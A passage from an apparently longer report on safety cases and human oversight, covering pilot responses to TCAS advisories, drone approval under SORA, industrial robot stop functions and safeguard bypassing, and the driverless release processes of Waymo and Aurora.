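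The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Pilots responded too weakly to three quarters of descend advisories above about 29,000 feet, so the common explanation that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and decide for themselves cannot account for all of the noncompliance. By the lenient method, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and business-jet pilots followed 40%.

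These figures also cast doubt on the assumption that crews will respond correctly to a recognisable warning. A collision advisory is spoken aloud, tells pilots what to do and is covered in their training. Pilots may respond differently to a failure warning, and many of the late responses did no harm. Even so, a manufacturer that wants credit for a less familiar pilot response should offer stronger evidence than expert judgement.

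### How the findings led to changes

Monitoring has changed the design of TCAS. Problems found in version 7.0 led to version 7.1, which replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", so pilots hear the required result directly.

Some Airbus aircraft now fly the manoeuvre automatically, and pilots have to watch the autopilot and take over if it does not reach the required vertical speed. The automation should reduce late and excessive responses, but supervising it brings the problems found in experiments on drivers.

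Airlines can also reduce the number of advisories. Levelling off accounted for 65% of the first advisories in the European study, typically because an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude too fast. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude.

They also recommend that airlines check every advisory in the flight recorder data. If the pilots filed a report, a safety manager can replay the flight with them and arrange more training if necessary. If they did not, usually only a designated person may contact them, to protect their identity. The guide recommends that airlines treat the discussion as a chance to learn and include surprise advisories in training where possible. IATA planned to add the lenient measure to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025 so that participating airlines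 could track their own results.

A developer of driverless vehicles could copy much of this process. It could record every alert and the human's response, compare that response with the one assumed in the safety case, and change the design when the two differ. But these records, like requests for remote help, would leave out dangers that the machine did not detect.

### A drone approval under SORA

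Many regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it.

In an invented example, a fixed-wing drone carries blood samples between two rural hospitals, out of the remote pilot's sight. It has a 2.5-metre wingspan, flies at 100 metres and has a top speed of 25 metres per second. Under SORA version 2.5, the main steps are:

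1. Score the ground risk. A drone of this size and speed over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre scores 5. The operator subtracts one point by showing that buildings would shelter most people, which leaves 4.
2. Classify the air risk. Low-level uncontrolled airspace over countryside falls into the second lowest of four classes.
3. Combine the two. The result is an assurance level from I to VI, in this case III.
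4. Meet the safety objectives. The level determines how strong the evidence must be on the drone, the operator, the crew and outside services. For some objectives a declaration is enough, while others need test results or an independent check.
5. Contain the drone. The operator shows that it will not fly into a neighbouring area where it could do more harm.

Level III corresponds to losing control of the operation no more than about once per 1,000 flight hours. By the 3 / *r* rule, 3,000 hours without a loss of control would support this with 95% confidence if the software and conditions stayed the same. Ten drones could complete that testing in 300 hours each. Testing can therefore provide direct evidence for this target, which is impractical for an airliner's 10⁻⁹ target.

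SORA gives the remote pilot only limited credit for avoiding other aircraft. In this air risk class, the operator must detect about half of nearby aircraft. A command must take effect within five seconds, and the drone must be able to descend to a safe height within a minute. These requirements are meant to remove only about a third of the remaining collision risk, a much more modest assumption than setting *m* to zero. Separate objectives cover the crew's training and fitness and the design of the control station.

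### Lost links and flight termination

The operator plans a flight area with a contingency margin around it. If the drone enters the margin, the pilot or the autopilot tries to bring it back. If it flies beyond the margin, the last resort may be flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight, for example by stopping the motor and opening a parachute. The drone should then come down inside a further buffer on the ground. A simple starting rule is to make this buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground, which is 100 metres in this example, though a drone that glides or drifts under a parachute may need a wider one.

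If the pilot takes three seconds to notice a deviation and the command takes one second to arrive, the drone covers 100 metres at top speed before the command reaches it. If the pilot takes twelve seconds, it covers 325 metres. The operator should therefore base the margin on slow responses rather than the average.

If the radio link fails, the pilot cannot override the drone, so it has to follow a plan set before take-off, such as circling while it tries to reconnect and then flying home. If the command to end the flight uses the same link, a single failure removes both the pilot's control and the last safeguard. The operator could use a separate link, or an independent device that ends the flight automatically at the boundary. But such a device could also bring down a healthy drone, so the dossier should include false activations as well as successful ones.

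A long record of good pilot interventions over a working link provides little evidence of how the drone will behave when the link fails. Testers would learn more by deliberately cutting the link at different points on the route and checking where the drone goes.

### A published drone safety case

*Assuring Ground-based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations* (Berthold, Denney, Pai and colleagues, 2014) describes a safety case for a NASA mission that studied Arctic sea ice with drones. US rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Remote pilots have no view from a cockpit, so the mission used a ground radar instead.

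The team set safety goals for the radar and its procedures, collected verification evidence and assembled an operational safety case, which the FAA approved. As far as the authors knew, it was the first successful use of this approach for non-military drones in US airspace.

A case like this relies on the radar detecting an aircraft, someone recognising the conflict, and the drone moving in time. An approver can add up the time each step takes and compare the total with the warning time the radar provides. Testing only the radar would leave out the human part of the delay, much as Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alerts.

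### Drone rules and guidance on machine learning

For years, the UK asked drone operators for an operating safety case. In April 2025 its Civil Aviation Authority introduced a UK version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which gives applicants a more standardized route. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted SORA 2.5 the same year as an accepted way to comply with EU drone rules.

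In August 2025, the FAA took a different approach and proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones flying beyond the operator's sight. The rules would replace many individual waivers with permits and certificates. The FAA expects these drones to be highly automated and overseen by flight coordinators, who would not need a pilot's licence. If regulators expect less manual flying, applicants will need more evidence about the drone's automatic responses and less about the operator's flying skill.

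Machine learning creates a further problem because engineers cannot trace a trained model's behaviour to written requirements as they can with conventional software. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA therefore asks for evidence about the training data, training process and model performance, along with explanations that users can understand. The agency followed this with a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025.

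The concept paper sorts applications by how much authority they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems work with a person as a team. Level 3 covers advanced automation, where a person can override the system's decisions at level 3A but not at 3B. The detailed guidance in the 2024 paper covers only levels 1 and 2. An applicant at level 3A would still have to show that the person can recognise a bad decision in time to override it.

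## Stop functions and safety files for industrial robots

Industrial robots have a red emergency stop button within reach of the people who work around them. European machinery law requires the button, but a manufacturer can rely on it very little, and far less than an aircraft maker can rely on a pilot. The safety argument for a robot rests mainly on automatic stops, so it depends on those stops working and on workers leaving them switched on.

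In an invented example, a warehouse robot stacks boxes on pallets. A fence with one door surrounds it on three sides. The fourth side is open so forklifts can collect the pallets, and a laser scanner there stops the robot if anyone comes too close.

### From risk assessment to declaration

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. As the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric explains, Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers its integration into a working system. Part 1 treats the robot "as an incomplete machine", in the words of ISO's *Robotics* (2025). The robot's own paperwork therefore cannot show that the pallet cell is safe, because that also depends on the gripper, the fence, the boxes and the people nearby. The integrator, the company that builds the cell, usually proceeds as follows:

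1. Assess the risks. The integrator defines the cell's limits, including foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards and estimates the severity and probability of harm.
2. Reduce them in a fixed order. Under European law, removing a hazard by design comes first, then safeguards, then warnings about the residual risk.
3. Specify safety functions. An example is "when the door opens, the robot stops". Each function gets a required performance level, a reliability grade from a to e.
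4. Validate. Engineers measure the stopping time with the heaviest load at full speed, walk into the scanner's field, and disconnect one of two redundant circuits to check that the other still stops the robot.
5. Compile the technical file and sign a declaration of conformity.

At performance level d, a safety function may fail dangerously at a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers commonly choose the level using a chart in another standard, ISO 13849-1, based on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the chart gives level e, or level d if the person could escape. The ability to escape therefore lowers the required level by one and raises the permitted failure rate by a factor of about ten. In aviation, a pilot's expected response can raise the permitted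 rate by a factor of 10,000.

The new edition also sets a minimum requirement, which limits how far an optimistic answer can lower it. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the automation company KEBA, gives this minimum as level d with an architecture in which a single fault does not disable the function. It also lists alternatives on a different reliability scale, one of which limits dangerous failures to 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the requirements now depend on which of two classes a robot is in.

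### Argument and checklist

The technical file has much in common with a safety case. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, the file must describe the machine and its intended use, the risk assessment, the protective measures, the residual risks and the test results. A reader could reorganize these into the context, claims and evidence of a safety case.

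Other parts are closer to a checklist. *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (ÚNMS SR, 2025), the Slovak edition of Part 1, includes a table that matches each legal requirement to clauses of the standard. The requirement for an emergency stop, for example, is matched to three clauses. An annex in Part 2 sorts safety functions into required, optional and conditional. An integrator can work through these lists without writing down why meeting the clauses makes a particular cell safe.

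This approach makes sense for ordinary cells because standards committees have already done much of the reasoning, and a small company that builds thirty similar cells a year could hardly write thirty original arguments. But it does not require anyone to record defeaters, and a cell can satisfy every clause even if a forklift driver takes a shortcut through it every morning. The integrator should have found the shortcut during the risk assessment, but the clause table will not reveal the omission if it didn't.

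For most machinery, the manufacturer can decide on release without outside approval. It can sign the declaration on its sole responsibility, but must then keep the file available to the authorities for at least ten years. An authority might not read the file until something has gone wrong.

### Why the emergency stop earns little credit

Under both the Machinery Regulation and the current Directive, emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Engineers call the emergency stop a complementary protective measure, meaning they add it after the safeguards have reduced the risk.

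A stop button works only if someone notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the button, and the person in danger may be unable to do any of this. A design that relied on a worker watching the robot all shift would also conflict with another rule in the Regulation, that designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The experiments on drivers support that rule.

The safety argument for a robot cell in effect assumes that nobody ever presses the stop button in time, so *m*, the share of dangerous errors the human misses, is one. An aircraft maker's assessment may assume that the human catches every such error, so *m* is zero.

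The emergency stop button is still useful because it can stop a robot that has trapped someone, or deal with a hazard that nobody foresaw. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must allow a restart without triggering one. ISO 10218 requires the button and specifies how reliable it must be, so an integrator has to prove that it works even though the safety argument barely depends on it.

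Records of emergency-stop presses are also hard to interpret because workers may press the button to clear a jam or end a shift. A count of presses then mixes routine stops with real emergencies, a problem that California's disengagement reports also had. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition adds a "normal stop" function, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. An integrator that wants to learn from the presses should record the reason for each one.

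### The protective stop and its distance

A protective stop halts the robot automatically when, for example, a door opens or a scanner detects someone, so no human has to recognise the danger. Engineers credit it with reducing risk because they can measure how reliably and quickly it works. The scanner, safety controller and brake each have a response time, and the integrator can check the total on the finished cell.

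The scanner must detect a person far enough away that the robot stops before they can touch it. A formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, gives the minimum separation distance:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards them, *T*ᵣ is the time before the robot starts to brake, and *T*ₛ is the time it then needs to stop. *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking. *C* allows for how far a person can reach past the point of detection, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring both positions.

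The table shows this calculation for the pallet cell. It uses the usual assumption that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. The scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and needs 0.4 seconds to stop. The middle column shows the same robot slowed to 0.3 m/s and braking equally hard. In the last column there is no scanner, and a colleague takes two seconds to notice the danger and press the emergency stop.

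| Distance in metres | Scanner, full speed | Scanner, slow robot | Colleague, full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 0.80 | 0.29 | 4.00 |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3.15 |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Reach | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Measurement error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Minimum separation | 2.20 | 1.28 | 8.40 |

A robot bolted to the floor may not be able to move the full distance assumed in the last column. But even excluding the robot's movement, the person would need to be almost five metres away when the colleague first had a chance to react, and few factories have that much space around every robot.

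The result depends on assumptions that can fail in use. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 metres before the robot stopped, 0.7 metres more than the calculation allows. If worn brakes or a heavier load raised the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the required distance would grow to about 2.7 metres. The safety file should therefore record the first measured stopping time and specify when to measure it again.

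A generous margin also causes more unnecessary stops, because a wider field detects more passing forklifts, and each stop holds up production. One solution is to have two zones, so that the robot slows down when someone enters the outer one and stops only when they get close.

### Safeguards that people switch off

A protective stop works only if it is active when someone enters the cell. Workers can disable the stop by taping over a sensor, bridging a switch or removing a guard. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied this practice for the German accident insurers because accident investigations suggested it was common and no reliable estimates existed. They found that workers had defeated around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, according to *Machine safety* (2012) by KAN, a German body that represents occupational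 safety interests in standards work. KAN notes that the problem affected newer machines on a large scale as well as old ones.

The insurers' research institute surveyed safety specialists again between late 2019 and summer 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that more than a quarter of all machines had bypassed safeguards, which caused about 10,000 occupational injuries a year, some of them fatal. Company management mostly tolerated the bypassing.

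The two surveys do not show that bypassing became less common, because the earlier one counted protective devices and the later one counted machines, which often have several such devices. Both rely on specialists' estimates. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, says the later survey's 839 participants were recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertising. People who had seen a lot of bypassing may have been more willing to take part. The surveys cover machinery in general, and bypassing may be more or less common in robot cells.

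Even so, the true figure would matter unless it were far lower. Suppose the scanner in the pallet cell fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the worst rate that level d allows, and each failure goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average. Faults then disable the scanner 0.1% of the time. If a technician also bridges it for two hours in every 80-hour production week, that disables it for another 2.5%.

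The proportion of unprotected entries could be even higher, because the technician bridges the scanner specifically to work near a moving robot. If 20% of all entries happen in those two hours, those entries are unprotected, and a scanner ten times more reliable would make almost no difference to how many entries are unprotected overall.

Machine design seems to be the main reason people bypass safeguards. KAN found that machines often lack a safe way to do setup, adjustment and troubleshooting. Hofmann, writing with the German insurers in *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022), likewise blames protective concepts that do not fit how people operate the machine, so that workers see the safeguards as harassment. The Machinery Regulation requires safeguards that are hard to bypass and still allow essential work. For jobs that need a safeguard switched off, it provides for a selectable mode that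 disables other modes and allows dangerous movements only in reduced-risk conditions and while the worker keeps a control pressed.

These surveys make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that bypassing is unforeseeable. The law defines foreseeable misuse as misuse that may result from readily predictable human behaviour, so bypassing belongs in the risk assessment.

### What nuisance stops and bypasses do to a claim

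Suppose the scanner stops the robot 40 times a shift, 38 of them because of forklifts or loose cardboard, and each stop delays work by 30 seconds. The crew loses 19 minutes a shift to false alarms. Presenting the 40 stops as 40 prevented injuries would be wrong, and an assessor who sees this many stops should doubt that the crew will leave the scanner switched on.

Frequent nuisance stops are a defeater for the assumption that the safeguard is active, even if nobody has found a bypass. A discovered bypass contradicts that assumption for the periods when it was in place. The integrator should then find out how long the bypass lasted and check similar cells for others, because a design that annoys one crew will probably annoy other crews.

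To address this doubt, the integrator could reshape the scanner's field, move the forklift lane or provide a proper setup mode, and then check whether nuisance stops fall. More reliability tests on the scanner would not resolve it. The integrator could also log when the scanner is active and inspect cells without warning during setup work. Until it has that evidence, it could limit the claim to automatic production and argue separately about setup. An unusually low number of stops may mean that the scanner has been bridged, since a bridged scanner produces none.

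### Proof from prior use

A manufacturer may argue that a safety function has already worked for long enough elsewhere, instead of analysing every part of it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls such a component "proven in use". The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The table applies the 3 / *r* rule for 95% confidence to the highest failure rate each level allows. The standard's guidance on pre-developed software uses the same calculation.

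| Level | Failure-free hours, for functions in frequent use | Failure-free demands, for functions in rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 30,000 |

These numbers are far easier to reach than those for self-driving cars. A fleet of 500 pallet cells, each running 6,000 hours a year, would reach the SIL 2 figure in one year. The tighter limit in KEBA's list, 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would take about 6.8 million hours, or a little over two years.

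The hours count only if the component has a clearly specified function and the same design as the units that supplied the record. A scanner with new detection software is a different component unless the manufacturer can show that the change does not affect the safety function. The conditions of use must also be the same, or close enough for the manufacturer to justify the comparison. A record from clean, dry warehouses is weak evidence of how a component will perform in a dusty foundry.

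The manufacturer also needs a complete record of dangerous failures, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. When a scanner fails to detect someone and nobody gets hurt, there is no stop to log and perhaps no complaint. A manufacturer that hears about only one in ten such failures needs ten times as many clean hours for the same confidence, or 30 million for SIL 2. Hours in which workers had bypassed the scanner should not count. Warranty returns are therefore a poor basis for the argument, and regular tests with a dummy would give a more complete record.

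The same method applies to emergency stop records. Monthly button tests in all 500 cells would produce 6,000 demands a year, and a year without a failure would exceed the SIL 3 figure. This would be good evidence that the robot stops when someone presses the button, but not that anyone would press it in time.

### A safety analysis for a collaborative robot

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) gives a partial safety analysis of a manufacturing cell at a UK company, which researchers reproduced in a testbed at the University of Sheffield. A worker shares the cell with a stationary robot arm and a spot welder. An earlier analysis led to two safeguards, a range finder and a light barrier, which stop the equipment if someone approaches the welder or reaches into the workbench while the robot or welder is active. The paper calls this an emergency stop, but by the usual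 distinction it is a protective stop because it activates automatically.

The analysis pairs each possible accident with a safety goal. For each underlying cause, it then specifies what the controller must do, such as switch to a safer mode, and how this removes the hazard. The researchers generate a controller from a model of the process and verify the model mathematically against these requirements. In safety-case terms, the claim is that the controller responds correctly to every listed hazard, and the mathematical verification is the evidence. The controller can also let the process resume after a hazard has passed, which could reduce the lost time that tempts people to bypass safeguards.

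The proof applies only to the model. For it to hold for the real robot, the hazard list must be complete, the sensors must detect people, and the robot must stop as quickly as the model assumes. An assessor would need the separation distance and measured stopping times to check the last assumption. The proof also does not cover workers' behaviour, since even a correct controller cannot respond to a light barrier that someone has bridged.

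Security is another source of doubt. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) explains that safety engineers are concerned with harm to people, while security engineers also protect processes, information and reputation. An attacker who changed the controller's settings could invalidate a safety claim without breaking any hardware. The paper says that people responsible for a system in operation should check that nothing violates earlier claims. For this cell, they could compare the installed software with the verified version and check that both sensors are still active.

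### Safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must not allow learned changes to settings or rules if those changes could create a hazard. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

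The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of products that will need an outside assessment, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A related category covers machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of these products can no longer simply declare their own conformity.

It is unclear how many products this covers because, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the much more common ones that learn during development and then stay fixed. The answer could determine whether outside assessment is compulsory for a scanner that recognises people with a fixed, trained model. Even on the narrow reading, devices that detect people are on a second list, where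 manufacturers can certify themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Whether a model is fixed or keeps learning also matters for proof from prior use. A fixed model can build up operating hours on an unchanged design, but a model that keeps learning in each warehouse becomes a slightly different component in each one. The manufacturer therefore cannot pool the hours from different warehouses without a separate argument that learning never makes the safety function worse.

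The Regulation also requires records that could help to investigate failures. Software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Logs of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after a software upload. However, these records exist only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the provisions give injured workers and safety representatives no access to them.

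Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission or the standards bodies provide AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that a manufacturer should in principle avoid two separate assessments, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

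The European Trade Union Confederation objects, in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. The objection has some merit, because the existing rules on self-evolving machines do not replace the AI Act's detailed requirements on data and quality management. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will be less strictly regulated than those products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

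A manufacturer that releases a learning safety function in early 2027 will therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation's own rules before the additional AI requirements exist. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes a further proposal to amend the Regulation, but that proposal concerns digitalisation and common specifications.

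## How companies decide on a release

Few companies have explained how they decide to remove the safety driver from a vehicle. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) reviewed what developers had published and found that even Waymo did not disclose its requirements for driving without safety drivers. Waymo has since published its release criteria, and Aurora has described how it completed the safety case for its driverless trucks. Both accounts leave out the numbers an outsider would need to check a decision.

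### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists the criteria that Waymo applies to each release candidate. A release candidate is a specific combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a specific use. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews release candidates against these criteria before it installs safety-relevant software updates, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The table sorts the criteria into three groups.

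| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from faults, design shortcomings and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
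| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that need retrieval |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance in set scenarios and in service |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
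| Handling problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, graded by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Gaps between how the vehicle should behave and how it does |
| | Field safety | New problems that appear in service |

### Where interventions enter

Human interventions are used most directly to predict collision risk. Waymo combines the collisions and near-collisions that happened with those that occur when engineers replay a drive without the human's action. Reviewers then ask how confident they can be in the predicted difference from human drivers, whether the predicted risk has risen since earlier releases, and how the vehicle behaves in particular kinds of interaction. Waymo's 2020 results reported only contacts, so including near-collisions fills a gap.

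Waymo also uses data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant". Using older data raises the problem of φ, the assessor's confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. Favarò and colleagues say that different kinds of data can give different degrees of confidence, but they don't explain how reviewers should decide whether an old takeover is still relevant.

Waymo considers records of rescues under its criterion for impeded progress. It distinguishes a stop, after which the car can continue, from a stranding, after which someone has to retrieve it. It sets target rates for blockages near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, trips the car cannot complete, and collisions that stopping may cause. These rates can account for duration, so a car that asks for advice at every junction and gets it within seconds might barely affect them. None of the twelve criteria, as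 published, limits how often cars may need advice, although several cover remote assistance as a source of risk.

Risk management can identify a problem from a takeover even if the takeover hardly changes the predicted collision rate. Suppose a safety driver takes over because the car is about to drive across a fire hose. With a *pᵢ* of 0.01, the event adds almost nothing to the rate, but it may reveal that the requirements don't cover fire hoses. Waymo rates such gaps by likelihood and severity. Any risk still above "very low" after mitigation becomes an escalated issue, which needs review and approval and must be resolved by a deadline.

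Field safety covers the period after release, when Waymo can suspend all or part of the service, as it did during the San Francisco power cut. The cars no longer have safety drivers, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as collisions, requests for help and complaints.

### Unpublished targets

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets for the criteria, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which metrics to use. That order is sensible for writing a standard, but readers cannot tell whether Waymo requires a predicted injury rate 10% or 80% below the human rate.

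Waymo does not formally rank its release criteria. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened. In practice some criteria carry more weight, partly because Waymo often uses new ones only for information at first. The company thinks it cannot yet combine all the risks into one number, so senior staff use their judgement to weigh the results together.

Rejecting every release that misses a target could block many safe ones. Suppose a safe release has a 5% chance of narrowly missing each of twelve targets, and the misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. However, tolerating misses could also let a dangerous release through. Waymo reduces this risk by setting or reconfirming its targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to relax once the results are in. It could also decide in advance which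 misses it would tolerate, and record its reasons whenever it approves a release that missed a target.

### From method owners to the Safety Board

Each evaluation method at Waymo has an owner, who proposes targets, writes a report on the release candidate and presents it to senior staff. A steering committee of technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and also approves the targets, so the same people decide how safe a release must be and whether it meets that standard.

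The board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. For example, it might allow more driving in a city whose weather the cars already handle well.

Favarò and colleagues treat the mileage cap as a way to control residual risk. The cap limits the total harm an unsafe release could do, but it does not reduce the danger to a pedestrian who crosses in front of one of the cars.

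A slow rollout also lets Waymo find out if its prediction was wrong, though this takes a long time when the events are rare. Suppose the board expects 0.3 airbag-level crashes per million miles and plans to halt the rollout if three happen in the first 2 million miles. If the true rate is four times higher, the fleet would average 2.4 such crashes over that distance, but there is a 57% chance it would have two or fewer. The board would also need to track more frequent events, such as minor contacts and hard braking.

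### How Aurora closes a claim

Aurora builds its decision around the safety case itself. For each claim, staff follow four steps:

1. Define early on what evidence would satisfy the claim.
2. Gather that evidence from teams across the company.
3. Have a dedicated safety case lead assess it. The lead can ask for more.
4. Close the claim once the evidence meets the definition.

Defining success early makes it harder to lower the standard to fit the results. This works best if the company records any later changes to the definition.

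Aurora tracks its progress with an Autonomy Readiness Measure, which stood at 97% at the end of October 2024. The company had promised not to launch until its safety case was closed. A percentage like this is useful for planning but does not measure risk. In a case with 400 claims, 97% would leave 12 open, and those could all concern paperwork or all concern pedestrians at night, so an approver should ask for a list of the open claims.

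Part of the evidence came from simulations of fatal crashes on the interstate between Dallas and Houston. Aurora replaced the driver who started each crash with its software and reported that none of the crashes would have happened. As with Waymo's reconstructions, this is an easier test than replacing the driver who had to respond.

The release process also examines the trucks' commercial performance, along with business and legal matters. Chief executive Chris Urmson is the accountable executive, and he and specialists from the safety, engineering, business, legal and product teams make the final decision. Aurora had already announced an April 2025 launch when the measure stood at 97%. Safety case leads who wanted more evidence in those last months would have known that gathering it might delay the launch, which is a good reason to protect their independence.

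Aurora removed operators from its trucks in steps. It first went from two operators in each truck to one. It then planned to run an empty truck without an operator, and after that to carry customers' freight, starting with a single truck. Aurora says that using one operator helped it fully implement remote assistance. Uber also went from two operators to one before the Tempe crash, so an approver should ask how Aurora checked that the remaining operator stayed attentive.

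### Observers return to Aurora's trucks

Aurora began its driverless service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and put a person back in the driver's seat less than three weeks later. In Aurora's *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Urmson explained that PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle. He said the safety case, with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, showed that the change was unnecessary. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) notes that he did not describe the parts and that PACCAR declined to comment.

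PACCAR's request was in effect a defeater from a company that knew the parts well. Aurora may have addressed the doubt in its safety case without persuading PACCAR, or PACCAR may have known something the safety case missed. Neither company has published anything that shows which explanation is right.

The accounts also differ on what the observer could do. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the software would do all the driving, including pulling over if necessary. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. The difference affects how to interpret the later mileage. If observers would take over in an emergency, the collision record reflects *e* × *m*, as for any supervised fleet; otherwise, the miles are effectively driverless. Aurora could help resolve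 this by publishing whether an observer has ever touched the controls while the system was driving.

By January 2026, Aurora (2026) had recorded 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions that it attributed to its system. Under the 3 / *r* rule, this excludes a rate above 12 such collisions per million miles with 95% confidence. That bound assumes the software and conditions stayed the same, but both changed. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, reports four major software releases since April 2025, which added night driving and new regions. Many of the trucks still carried observers in February 2026 because manufacturers required them.

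Aurora eventually removed the observers by switching to another manufacturer's trucks. It had planned to do so in the second quarter of 2026 but launched on 22 July, with International trucks and new hardware. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the company closed a safety case before the launch, and that on some trips a roadside assistance worker may ride in the rear but does not supervise the driving. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* cites Morgan Stanley analysts as saying that PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved operation without an observer. Aurora therefore removed the observers without resolving PACCAR's doubt about its own vehicles.

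The expansion has been slower than planned. In February Aurora expected more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In December *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) reported just over 20 built or in the fleet, with 20 more due each week. At that pace Aurora would end the year with about 100.

### Evidence that nobody looks for

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. When BAE presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief,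 shared by the people writing the safety case, that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over thirty years.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of safety. She argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

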